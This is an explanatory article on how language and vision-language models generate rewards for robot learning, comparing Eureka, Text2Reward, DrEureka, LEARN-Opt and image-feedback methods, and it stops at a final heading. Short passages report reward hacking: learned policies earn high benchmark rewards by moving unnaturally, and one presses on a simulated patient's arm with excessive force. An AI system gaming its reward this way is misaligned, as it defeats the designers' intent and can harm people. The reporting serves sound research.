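# Learning rewards from AI feedback on images, without simulator state or environment code

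## What a reward generator may be given: state, source code and images

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot's workspace, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. It learns by changing its behaviour to increase its total reward. For most of the field's history, people wrote the rule that computes the reward. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text, to generate rewards. In some of this work, the model writes a reward program, code that computes a reward from facts about the environment. In other work, the model judges camera images of the agent against a sentence such as "open the drawer". The two approaches need different kinds of access to the environment.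 For example, a reward program may use the exact positions of objects, which a simulator can supply but a real kitchen cannot.

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, set out the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. At each time step t the environment is in some state s, a full description of the situation. The agent picks an action a according to its policy π(a | s), which assigns a probability to every action in every state. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and pays a reward r. The agent's aim is the highest expected return, the sum

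r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. An observation is whatever information about the state actually reaches the agent: in a simulator that can be the whole state, while a robot with a camera gets a picture.

### A robot arm and a drawer

*Meta-World* (2019) introduced a benchmark, usually written MetaWorld, of 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated robot arm. One task is to open a drawer, which the simulator treats as an object on a sliding joint. The policy controls the arm with four numbers per step, three to move the gripper through space and one to open or close its fingers.

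MetaWorld describes each moment of this scene with 39 numbers. Eighteen cover the present: three coordinates for the gripper, one number for how far it is open, three coordinates and a four-number orientation for a first object, and the same seven for a second. Another eighteen give the same measurements for the previous step, and the last three give the position of the goal. The drawer task has one object, so the seven numbers for a second are zeros. The numbers are unlabeled, and their meanings are given in the source code and the documentation. The documentation can be wrong, as on the Farama Foundation's *State Space* page, part of the benchmark's official manual, which gives the length of the state as nine directly above a table of indices that runs to eighteen.

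A real arm could work out its gripper's position from its own joints, but not the coordinates of the drawer handle. Those coordinates are privileged state, exact values from inside the simulator that a robot's sensors would not provide. A camera gives only pixels, about 150,000 colour values for an image of 224 by 224, so the handle's position has to be inferred from them.

With the state in hand, a reward for the drawer is a line of arithmetic. *Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has one for DrawerWorld, a variant of the MetaWorld drawer tasks. Write h for the position of the hand, p for the handle and g for the place where the handle should end up:

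r = −‖h − p‖ + 1000 · exp(−‖p − g‖² / 0.01)

The first term draws the hand toward the handle, and the second applies only once the hand is close to it. With distances in metres, the second term is worth about 18 when the handle is 20 cm short of its goal, 368 at 10 cm and 1,000 on arrival. The paper prints the exponent without its minus sign, presumably a typesetting error. As printed, the term would give about 54,600 when the handle is 20 cm away and 1,000 when it reaches the goal, so an agent that maximised it would keep the drawer out of position.

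### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

The simplest reward for this task is sparse, giving 1 if the drawer is open and 0 if not. It is hard to misinterpret, but an arm that moves at random rarely opens a drawer, so early attempts all score zero and give the agent nothing to learn from. A dense reward also gives credit for partial progress, as the formula above does for reaching the handle. This helps the agent learn, but the agent may keep collecting partial rewards instead of opening the drawer. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the designer's trade-off as one between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with the intention, and rewards that are well aligned but too sparse for efficient learning.

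Designers mostly settle the trade-off by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose writers disclosed how they designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they started with a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or the terms until the agent learned a satisfactory policy.

Access to simulator state does not by itself make a good reward, as MetaWorld's history shows. Its developers, specialists who could use every variable in the simulator, first wrote a single reward for picking up an object and placing it beyond a wall, then cut it down to fit the other tasks. According to McLean and colleagues, on some of those tasks optimising the resulting reward never produced a policy with a high success rate. The developers then wrote 50 mostly new rewards, aiming for PPO, a standard learning algorithm, to master each task within 20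 million steps. PPO reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the tasks. Users can still choose either set, as the Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions* page explains. McLean and colleagues trained PaCo, a method that learns ten tasks with one policy, on each set, and it succeeded 26.2% of the time with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new.

A reward can also train a policy well enough and still include a term irrelevant to the task. MetaWorld's reward for sweeping a cube into a hole also rewards grasping the cube, though a push is enough. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, suspect that this term explains why a reward learned from a VLM's comparisons of images outperformed one learned from comparisons made with the hand-written reward. In worse cases, called reward hacking, a policy exploits errors in the reward to earn a high reward without doing the task. *A Bird's-Eye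 View of Iterative Reward Design* reports nine learned policies that earned at least three quarters of the benchmark's own reward on two HumanoidBench tasks, walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid. Two human raters found all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place earned about as much.

### The separate things a method may need

An automatic reward design method may need access to at least seven different things to produce a reward or to train a policy on it. Each such requirement is an access assumption. Descriptions of these methods often reduce the assumptions to one contrast, code and state versus images.

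| What the method gets | When | In the drawer task |
|---|---|---|
| Environment source code, or a list of variables | Once, while a model writes the reward | The program that defines arm and drawer, or a note that positions 4 to 6 hold the handle's coordinates |
| State values | At every computation of the reward | The handle's coordinates at this moment |
| A fitness function, meaning a trusted score for a finished policy | After each round of training | The share of attempts that opened the drawer |
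| Demonstrations or goal images | Before or during training | A recording of a person steering the arm, or a picture of the open drawer |
| The benchmark's own reward | During training, or when ranking candidate rewards | The developers' hand-written formula |
| Control over rendering and starting positions | While setting up the experiment | A camera aimed at the drawer, an invisible arm, a gripper that starts beside the handle |
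| State as input to the policy | At every action, even after training ends | All 39 numbers |

Source code and state values are the two inputs most easily confused. A language model needs the names and meanings of the variables once, when it writes the reward program, but the program needs their values at every step of every later training run. Replacing the source code with a short description of the variables therefore removes the need for the code but not for the state values. A method can also use source code without state values, since a reward program can take pixels as its input.

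The reward and the policy also have separate inputs. In DrawerWorld, the policy receives pixels, while the reward is computed from the positions of the hand, handle and goal. Wang and colleagues use images for the reward instead. On the ordinary MetaWorld drawer, their reward model, a neural network that outputs a reward, takes images, and their policy takes the 39 numbers. Calling either system "image-based" is misleading unless one specifies which part takes images.

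Many code-writing methods work in rounds: a language model proposes several reward programs, the system trains a policy with each, and it uses a score, called a fitness function, to choose which program to keep and revise. The fitness function is easy to overlook because it is used only after the reward exists. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls a method supervised if this score comes from the benchmark and unsupervised if the method never uses the benchmark's score. Eureka, a code-writing method from 2023, is supervised. RDA is unsupervised because its score comes from a VLM that rates frames sampled across an attempt, although the reward is still a program.

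The same work introduced two methods, ERA-S and ERA-U, that differ only in how they rank candidate programs. ERA-S uses the benchmark's reward, and ERA-U uses a VLM's rating of task progress. In a pooled ranking over 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, so in this comparison ranking with the benchmark's reward helped but was not necessary for good results. Neither method relies purely on code or purely on images. Both hide the benchmark's reward from the model that writes the programs, but ERA-S still uses that reward to select the best one. ERA-U does not use it at all, but its VLM also receives state values along with the frames.

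Control over the simulator can also help a reward generator, though this is less obvious. For the MetaWorld tasks, Wang and colleagues moved the camera to put the target object near the centre of the picture, started the gripper close to that object, and made the arm transparent in the images so that the VLM could focus on the object. These changes don't give the reward model any coordinates or require a language model to read code, but making a solid arm transparent is easy only in a simulator. For real robots, Wang and colleagues suggest inpainting, which uses software to paint the arm out of the picture.

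### Where the contrast comes from

The papers that proposed image-based methods drew the contrast between code and images. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods in which a language model writes the reward "usually assume access to the environment code", depend on exact low-level state and scale poorly to complicated objects. Their best example is cloth. A program that rewards folding has to track many separate points on the fabric, and the relevant points can change from one fold to the next, whereas a VLM can compare two pictures of the cloth. They also objected that when a language model compares written descriptions of two situations, those descriptions come from the simulator's state. In their own method, RL-VLM-F, a VLM judges which of two images is closer to the goal. They say it needs only the agent's visual observations and a sentence stating the goal.

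A year later Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, made the same claim for ERL-VLM, which asks a VLM to rate one image or clip at a time. It works, they write, "without requiring privileged state information or access to environment source code", and they name five earlier works that did require them:

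- Eureka, in which a language model writes reward programs and revises them after seeing training results
- Text2Reward, which also turns a task description into reward code
- RoboGen, which generates simulated robot tasks for training
- Code as Reward, in which a VLM produces the reward program
- AutoReward, which applies language models to reward design for autonomous driving

Wang and colleagues had cited the first three and qualified the claim with "usually". The longer list has no such qualifier, and its "or" doesn't make clear which of the five needed source code, state or both. Code as Reward is the one entry that may not belong, because its programs can start from pictures of the task.

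The claim of Luu and colleagues also applies only to the reward. In their MetaWorld experiments, as in those of Wang and colleagues, the policy takes the full 39-number state as input, and the images leave out the robot. Both groups compared their methods with others that also work from images and a sentence, using the benchmark's own reward as a reference, but neither tested against a method that writes code. This is a fair way to compare image-based methods, but it doesn't measure how much the extra access required by Eureka and the other code-writing methods would have helped.

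*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026), a survey that proposes no method of its own, draws much the same distinction. It sorts reward models by their inputs and outputs. A model can receive a single observation, a sequence of observations, or two or more situations to compare, and the survey places RL-VLM-F in this last group. The remaining input category is "state-access interfaces", which cover environment code, simulator interfaces, training statistics and proprioceptive features (a robot's sense of its own joints). Eureka, Text2Reward and Code as Reward are in this category, as is Language2Rewards, another system that turns instructions into reward code. The survey does not list RoboGen or AutoReward there.

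They separately classify methods by how each one learns its goal, which can be from language, from a goal image or demonstration, or from a formal condition on the state. They also classify methods by output, which can be a score for each situation, a change in progress, a ranking, or an executable reward function. A method can belong to several categories. Code as Reward appears under state access, visual goals and programmatic goals, which fits the doubt about its place on Luu and colleagues' list.

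Zhang and colleagues consider state access highly effective where the relevant variables are explicitly available, but often unrealistic on physical robots, where such variables tend to be noisy, incomplete or missing. That second judgment fits some variables better than others. A real arm always has its joint readings, but there is no clean variable for a drawer handle or a cloth outside the simulator.

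Images can also omit information needed to judge success, although an open drawer is easy to recognize. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two people watched recordings of trained policies and rated how far each task got. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on MetaWorld, but only 0.26 on HumanoidBench and 0.36 on Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks such as scratching a patient's arm. Success there can depend on contact force, which images barely show. One policy for the scratching task scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons.

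## Reward programs written from environment code

A reward program can penalize contact force, which an image barely shows, because the simulator already computes the force and a line of code can subtract it from the reward. Eureka, the best-known system in which a language model writes such programs, depends on this access to the simulator's internal values. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) applied Eureka to 29 simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to throwing objects from one robotic hand to another.

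### How Eureka searches for a reward

Eureka starts from the environment's source code, with any existing reward removed. An automatic script reduces this code to the part that defines the state and action variables. In Isaac Gym, the simulator for all 29 tasks, this part is usually a single function that collects positions, velocities and forces into the list of numbers the policy receives. Shortening the code makes it fit in the language model's input. It also hides the simulator's internal workings, so the same prompt can work with other simulators.

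The language model, GPT-4, receives this extract with a short description of the task, such as "To open the cabinet door", and some general advice on writing rewards. The advice includes one strict rule, that a program may take as input only variables the environment already defines. The program must also report each of its terms and their total.

GPT-4 then writes 16 programs independently. Some crash, but at least one of the first 16 ran in every environment. Each working program becomes the reward for a full training run with PPO, and the fitness function scores the resulting policy.

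The best program of the round goes back to GPT-4 with a text summary of its training, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. The summary lists the values of every reward term and of the fitness function at regular points during training. According to the prompt, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole program if success stays near zero, and should rescale, rewrite or drop any term that barely changes, because the policy is not learning to increase it. If the task is to open a drawer, for example, the term for approaching the handle might rise while the term for pulling stays flat. GPT-4 could not tell which of the two to fix from a fitness score of zero alone.

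GPT-4 then writes 16 new programs, and the cycle repeats. Only the best program and its summary pass from one round to the next, so GPT-4 has no record of what failed two rounds earlier.

A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, since any one of them may settle on a mediocre program. The cost per task is therefore up to

5 searches × 5 rounds × 16 programs = 400 training runs,

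less the programs that crash. For all 29 tasks the total could reach 11,600. Isaac Gym made this affordable because it runs on graphics processors, and one search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 chips. Nobody could have a physical robot learn a task from scratch 400 times just to find out which reward to use.

### What Eureka achieved in 2023

Ma and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. They reported that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, but this figure seems to include ties. Eureka matched or exceeded the expert rewards on all 9 tasks that come with Isaac Gym and on 15 of 20 tasks for two robotic hands, which makes 24 of 29, or 83%.

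The comparison between Eureka's rewards and the expert rewards was biased in both directions. The benchmarks' makers had tuned the training settings for the expert rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose its reward from hundreds of candidates using the same fitness function used to score the comparison, while the expert rewards stayed fixed.

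For the Isaac tasks, Ma and colleagues put scores on a common scale:

(score with the tested reward − score with the sparse reward) / |score with the expert reward − score with the sparse reward|

The sparse reward here is the fitness function itself, used directly for training. On the scoring scale, a reward no better than this gets 0, and one as good as the expert's gets 1. When GPT-4 received only the fitness values, without a breakdown by reward term, the average score fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. Revision also helped more than extra first attempts, as two rounds of 16 programs did better than 32 programs written in one round.

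In another test, the search started from the expert's reward instead of GPT-4's first attempt. On every task tested, it produced a better reward than either the expert or an ordinary Eureka search did. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at picking the relevant variables but less good at combining them.

### The fitness function is privileged too

All of these searches relied on a fitness function, which also needs privileged state. In the Isaac task closest to the MetaWorld drawer, an arm must open a cabinet, and the fitness function checks whether `cabinet_pos`, the simulator's exact measure of how far the cabinet has opened, exceeds 0.39. Most of the two-handed tasks have similar tests, such as whether a block lies within 0.2 of a bucket. Even if GPT-4 wrote a program that took only pixels, Eureka would still need these variables to tell a good program from a bad one.

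Somebody must also write the fitness function. This is much easier than writing a dense reward, because the function only has to recognise success, not guide learning. It is harder when success depends on how the task is done. To teach a simulated humanoid to run naturally, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with remarks from a person who watched the result. Most of the 20 people who compared the videos preferred the new gait to the one from the ordinary search, though it was a bit slower. This version needs no fitness function, but a person has to watch every round.

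The environment's source code is the easiest of Eureka's requirements to do without. Ma and colleagues note that an interface listing the state variables would be enough when the code is unavailable.

### A reward program for a drawer

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *TEXT2REWARD*, published a program that GPT-4 wrote for opening a cabinet drawer in ManiSkill2, another benchmark of simulated manipulation. With simpler names, it comes down to this:

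```
def drawer_reward(gripper, handle_points, opening,
                  target, drawer_still, action):
    reach  = -0.4 * closest_distance(gripper, handle_points)
    pull   =  0.4 * (opening - target)
    effort = -0.2 * size(action)
    rest   =  1.0 if drawer_still else 0.0
    return reach + pull + effort + rest
```

The first term draws the gripper to the nearest point on the handle, the second grows as the drawer opens, and the third discourages violent movements. The fourth pays a bonus when the drawer is at rest. The program needs six values at every step of training:

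| Value | What it holds | Privileged? | Where a real robot might get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gripper` | Position of the fingers | No | The arm's own joint readings |
| `handle_points` | Points covering the surface of the handle | Yes | A depth camera, plus software that finds the handle |
| `opening` | How far the drawer has slid | Yes | A sensor fitted to the drawer, or an estimate from images |
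| `target` | The opening that counts as success | Yes | A person who measures the drawer once |
| `drawer_still` | Whether the drawer is at rest | Yes | Repeated estimates of its position |
| `action` | The latest command to the motors | No | The robot's controller |

An ordinary camera image contains none of these six values in usable form. The robot can supply two of them, and the other four describe the drawer. The benchmark's expert reward for the task also uses other data from the simulator, including a stored list of good grips for that particular handle.

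GPT-4's program also has a flaw that gives an arm most of the available reward even if it never touches the drawer. A closed drawer is at rest, so it earns the full bonus of 1.0 at every step, while pulling the drawer open by 30 cm raises the second term by only 0.12. The bonus was presumably meant for a drawer that stays open, but the program doesn't check whether the drawer is open. How much this matters depends on how fast a drawer can move and still count as at rest.

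### Descriptions and building blocks made by experts

Text2Reward gives GPT-4 a compact outline of the environment instead of its raw source code. An expert who knows the environment writes the outline as a set of Python classes, which are templates for kinds of object. For example, the class for a rigid object lists its position, orientation and velocity, and the class for the robot includes a function that checks whether it has grasped something. Short comments explain each entry. The prompt also lists common components of a manipulation reward, such as the distance from gripper to object. One outline can serve many tasks in the same environment, but the finished program still needs the state values.

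The method runs the program to catch errors, which cuts the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero, and then trains a policy. It has no fitness function or automatic search. If the policy performs poorly, a person watches the video and describes what went wrong. In a cube-stacking task, the robot put one cube on another but did not let go. After a person pointed this out, GPT-4 added a reward for releasing the cube. With two rounds of such feedback, the success rate of the best programs rose from zero to nearly 100%.

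Xie and colleagues tested Text2Reward on 17 manipulation tasks, ten from MetaWorld and seven from ManiSkill2. On 13 of them, policies trained with GPT-4's programs did about as well as, or better than, those trained with expert rewards, in both success rate and speed of learning. On the MetaWorld drawer task, GPT-4's reward led to a higher success rate than the expert's, even though Xie and colleagues had chosen the training settings to suit the expert rewards. For some of the ManiSkill2 results, they also gave GPT-4 an expert-written reward for the most similar other task.

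Text2Reward needs much less compute than Eureka because it skips the search. Xie and colleagues trained one MetaWorld policy in about half an hour on a single graphics processor. At that speed, Eureka's 400 runs would take 200 hours for the drawer task alone. The slowest ManiSkill2 tasks took ten hours per policy, so 400 runs would take 4,000 hours.

Language to Rewards came a few months before both systems and left less to the language model. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, wrote a set of reward terms by hand, and GPT-4 only chose among them and filled in numbers. The reward has the form

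R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from meeting a condition and equals zero when the condition holds. For a condition on the height of the robot's body, for instance, rᵢ is the current height minus the target height ψ. The function nᵢ turns this difference into a penalty, and wᵢ sets the penalty's weight. GPT-4 picks the terms, the values of ψ and the weights.

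In Yu and colleagues' system, GPT-4 writes a reward in two stages. It first describes the motion in words, using a template that people have written for that type of robot, and then turns the description into calls to hand-written reward terms. Without the description stage, GPT-4 often rewarded a drawer for being open but omitted the term for bringing the hand to the handle. The full system reliably handled 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which GPT-4 combined ready-made movements without using a reward.

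The hand-made terms also limit what the rewards can express. Xie and colleagues adapted the method to ManiSkill2, where it worked well on only two tasks. One failure involved pushing an office chair, which ManiSkill2 represents as a point cloud, a large set of points on its surface. The hand-made terms treat an object as a single point. Someone could write a new term for point clouds, but each new kind of object may then need more expert work. In Eureka and Text2Reward, GPT-4 can write such terms itself.

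The remaining two code-writing systems on Luu and colleagues' list are less closely comparable. *RoboGen* (2023) needs a simulator but no existing benchmark, and it sets up the scenes itself, so the objects' positions are available from the start. AutoReward, for autonomous driving, needs a text description of the environment and a person's feedback on each trained agent, according to Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. The similarly named *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a different system, for the video game Minecraft, in which one language-model component writes the reward, another reviews it, and a third studies failed attempts. After a death in lava, for example, the third component suggests a penalty for touching lava.

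Eureka normally uses both the environment's source code and its state, while Text2Reward needs the state and an expert's outline, so Luu and colleagues' claim fits the two methods differently.

### Does privileged state matter after training?

A reward program's reliance on privileged state should not matter if a good simulator exists, because the reward is needed only while the policy is learning. The policy can learn in the simulator, where every variable is available, and then control the robot without computing any reward. The reward program can therefore use the coordinates of a drawer handle even though they are unavailable in a real kitchen.

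This reply does not apply to Language to Rewards, because it has no finished policy. Instead, a planner continually recomputes the robot's movements using the reward and a simulated copy of the scene. To control a real arm, Yu and colleagues therefore had to reconstruct the state from sensors. They detected objects in camera images with a model, fitted a box around each object using depth measurements, and located the table with a printed marker.

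Text2Reward trains policies, and Xie and colleagues moved two of them, for picking up and stacking cubes, from the simulator to a real arm. They also had to estimate where the objects were. Segment Anything, a model that outlines the objects in an image, found the cubes, and a depth camera supplied points on their visible surfaces, which the system used to estimate each cube's position and orientation. The policies took the cubes' positions as input, so they would have needed these estimates whatever reward they were trained with. Xie and colleagues show both tasks succeeding but give no success rate, so the effect of estimation errors is unknown. Cubes are also among the easiest objects to locate this way, whereas a crumpled cloth has no single position and orientation to estimate.

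*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a successor to Eureka from largely the same team, avoids the problem by training policies that need only what the real robot can sense. For a four-legged robot, it used a teacher policy with privileged simulator state to train a student policy that had only the robot's sensors. For a robotic hand that turns a cube, the policy received the hand's current and recent joint angles, but never the cube's position. The best of these policies turned the real cube by 9.4 radians in 20 seconds, about one and a half full turns, compared with 3.2 radians for a human-designed set-up. These are the clearest cases in favour of the reply, because the reward could use the simulator's state during training and the robot did not need it afterwards.

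In the same experiments, the original Eureka produced a policy that failed to move the four-legged robot at all on a real five-metre track. In a simulator, a policy can often raise its score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, and a search that ranks rewards by simulated fitness will favour rewards that permit such behaviour. Better access to the simulator would not fix the problem, because the fitness function scores policies in simulation rather than on the real robot.

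DrEureka adds an instruction for GPT-4 to include reward terms for safe, smooth movement. It also varies the simulator's physics during training, a technique called domain randomisation, so that the policy can work in a world slightly different from the simulated one. To set limits on this variation, it changes one physical quantity at a time, such as friction, and records the values at which an early policy still works. GPT-4 then chooses ranges within those limits.

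Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 do this 16 times and trained policies for each choice. On the real track, the robot averaged 1.66 metres per second, compared with 1.32 when humans designed the reward and physics ranges. With the safer reward but no domain randomisation, it averaged 1.21, so the safer reward seems to account for most of the improvement over Eureka's average of zero.

A "good simulator" is still a demanding condition. Both robots already had open-source simulators and training code that other researchers had shown to work on the physical machines. Ma and colleagues also could not reliably pick the best of the 16 choices in simulation, so they tested all of them on the robot. But the simulator did not have to be exact. They trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, whose soft, bouncy surface Isaac Gym cannot model accurately. The robot stayed on a real ball for 15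 seconds on average in the laboratory, with a strap to prevent falls, and for more than four minutes outdoors.

DrEureka's policies don't use cameras, so these successes are little evidence of how well the method would work with drawers or cloth, where the robot has to see what it is handling. Real-world tests of any kind are also rare in this line of work. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) compares seven systems in which language models write rewards or training tasks, and lists only DrEureka and Language to Rewards as evaluated on real robots.

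The reply is therefore correct for walking and for turning a cube, where using privileged state in the reward caused no problems once the robot was deployed. It is no longer correct if the robot is meant to keep learning in the kitchen, because the reward program would again need the position of the drawer handle at every step.

### Code-writing methods in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have tried to get more out of each training run. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses Eureka's lack of memory. Its system keeps a table of all the state variables, with how often earlier programs used each one and how successful those programs were. GPT-4 then favours variables that have a good record but that it has seldom tried. The system used the same budget as Eureka, five rounds of 16 programs. It still needs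 a success test written in code, but if none exists, a language model can write one using another task's test as a guide. *MLREF* (2026) aims for efficiency by reusing modules of reward code.

GT Sophy, an agent that plays the realistic racing game Gran Turismo 7, had already beaten top human players with a reward that specialists refined over a long time. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, asked whether language models could design a reward to match it, starting from the instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

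The game's code is too large to fit in a prompt, so the language model received a list of state variables with their types and explanatory comments. The researchers acknowledge that they put effort into naming and commenting the variables well. Good sportsmanship is hard to define in code, so the system ranked the trained agents using a VLM's pairwise comparisons instead of a fitness function. A researcher then watched the winner and wrote comments for the next round. Each search had four rounds, and in each round the language model wrote ten reward programs and the system trained agents with five of them.

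With a researcher's comments, three of ten searches produced an agent that finished higher on average than GT Sophy in races that began from last place against 19 cars driven by the game. An agent counted as finishing last if it spent more time colliding or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. All ten searches produced an agent that stayed within this limit. When a language model's comments replaced the researcher's, only three did, and one of them beat GT Sophy. A system using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the models of the time, could thus design rewards for a champion-level racer without human involvement, but not reliably.

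The search took a lot of computing time even at this reduced scale. A standard GT Sophy agent trains for about ten days on one A100 chip and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each training run within a search took a fifth as long, or about two days, so the 20 runs in a search would occupy that equipment for about 40 days. A full Eureka search with 400 runs would occupy it for about 800 days.

All 200 programs that Ma, Subramanian and colleagues analysed rewarded progress and penalised collisions and leaving the track. By adjusting only the terms' weights, the researchers could make nearly any program agree almost perfectly with the best one. This suggests that a language model can choose the right terms from a list of well-named variables, and that most of the search effort goes into finding their weights. However, retraining with adjusted weights did not always close the performance gap. In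 one of two cases, the agent finished higher but collided more often.

The VLM that chose between programs in the Gran Turismo study received state values as well as images, as did the one in ERA-U from 2026. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues measured how much the state values helped by comparing the VLM's choices with those of people who knew the game. The VLM agreed with people 74% of the time when it had both video and the recorded state of the race, 71% with the state alone, and 63% with video alone. Two people agreed with each other 79% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%.

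## Replacing source code with descriptions, captions or goal images

The Gran Turismo researchers replaced the game's code with a list of variables and the fitness function with a VLM. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) tried to avoid both source code and preset scores using only language models. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a page describing the robot and a sentence stating the task.

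### A prose description instead of code

In LEARN-Opt, a language model first uses the description to identify which quantity each position in the state vector holds. It then writes eight reward programs, and the system trains a policy with each, much as Eureka does. Afterwards, the system runs every policy and records the states and actions in a table with named columns.

Since there is no fitness function, language models write a substitute. One model reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a way to measure it, such as average forward speed for a running robot. Another writes code that computes this measurement from the recorded table and ranks the candidates. The system does this three times, and the three ranking programs vote on the best reward program. The language model then writes eight variations of the winner, and the cycle repeats. The ranking programs are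 ordinary code, so they can score later rounds without another call to a language model.

Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five tasks in Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap language model, and ran each method ten times per task. They then trained policies with each final reward from four new random starting points and scored them with measures they had written by hand:

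| Task and measure | Benchmark's own reward | Eureka: best run / average | LEARN-Opt: best run / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole: squared angle error, in thousandths (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 / 5.02 | 3.40 / 5.59 |
| Hover a quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.75 |
| Run with a four-legged "ant": forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 |
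| Run with a humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 |
| Open a cabinet: share of time steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 |

LEARN-Opt's best run beat Eureka's best on three of the five tasks. However, Cardenoso and Caarls used their hand-written measures, which LEARN-Opt is supposed to make unnecessary, to pick the best of the ten runs. Someone without such a measure would need another way to choose, or would have to expect a result near the average. On average, both methods did worse than the benchmark's own reward on every task, and LEARN-Opt did worse than Eureka on three.

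A trusted score also made the search more consistent on some tasks. When Cardenoso and Caarls used the hand-written measures in LEARN-Opt's search, the ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The cabinet result hardly changed, and pole balancing got worse.

Source code also helped least on the cabinet task, so a good description can evidently be more useful than the program it describes. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's low score there to a gap between the stated objective and the information in the code given to the language model.

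### What the description contains

The description for the pole task defines four numbers: the pole's position and velocity, and the cart's position and velocity. It also gives the range of starting values and the conditions that end an attempt. The quadcopter's description defines twelve numbers, including the distance to the target along each axis. Because these descriptions are annotated lists of state variables, LEARN-Opt doesn't need the source code, but its reward programs still read the state.

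Cardenoso and Caarls did not give the language model any source code, but they had to read some to write the description. Isaac Lab had no official documentation for these tasks, so they adapted another simulator's manual and filled the gaps from Isaac Lab's code. For a commercial robot with a proper manual, an engineer could presumably write the description without reading the code.

LEARN-Opt does reduce the need for access to internal variables. In the Isaac Lab version of Eureka, the fitness function for the ant and the humanoid uses an internal variable that is not among the observations the policy receives. LEARN-Opt's judges use only recorded observations and actions. A real robot can supply the same kind of data if it can log everything its policy receives.

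### Language models that judge text

A language model can also judge behaviour directly, without writing a reward program, if the behaviour is first converted to text. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) did this with GPT-3 a few months before Eureka appeared. The prompt contains a description of the task, the user's objective, an account of what the agent just did, and the question of whether the behaviour meets the objective. A short program converts the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

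One test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The agent played the second player and had to learn a particular user's preference, such as rejecting any share below 30%. The prompt contained either ten labelled examples or one example with a short explanation, but never stated the rule itself.

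GPT-3 labelled new offers about as accurately as a conventional model when both had the same ten examples. With only one example, GPT-3 remained accurate but the conventional model got worse, because GPT-3 could use the explanation that came with the example. Removing the explanation lowered GPT-3's labelling accuracy by about 32% on average. Kwon and colleagues also trained agents for simple two-player games and a negotiation task. Across their tests, agents trained with GPT-3's rewards matched the user's objective about 35% more accurately than the baseline agents.

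For each task, Kwon and colleagues wrote a parser by hand that turns the state and action into a sentence describing the agent's behaviour. This is easy in the Ultimatum Game, where a sentence such as "the first player offers $3 out of $10" leaves nothing out. In the drawer task, a parser would need the position of the drawer, so the method would still depend on privileged state even though the language model would read only text.

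A language model can replace a hand-written parser for turning numerical records of behaviour into prose. Cardenoso and Caarls describe LLM4PG, in which a language model writes these descriptions and then compares them in pairs. The system still needs a source for the numerical records.

NetHack, a dungeon game drawn with text characters, doesn't have this problem because it prints messages as the player explores. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model compare pairs of these messages and trained a reward function on its answers. For example, the model associated staircases with progress and chose a message about a staircase over "It's solid stone." The reward function assigns a number to any message the game prints, so the method needs neither NetHack's source code nor its internal variables.

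However, the method can only reward what the messages mention. NetHack's message line is often empty, and when the model compared an empty message with "It's solid stone," it rated neither as better. The language model must also contain some knowledge of the game. Another model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described NetHack as a first-person shooter when asked about it.

### Why cloth is hard to caption

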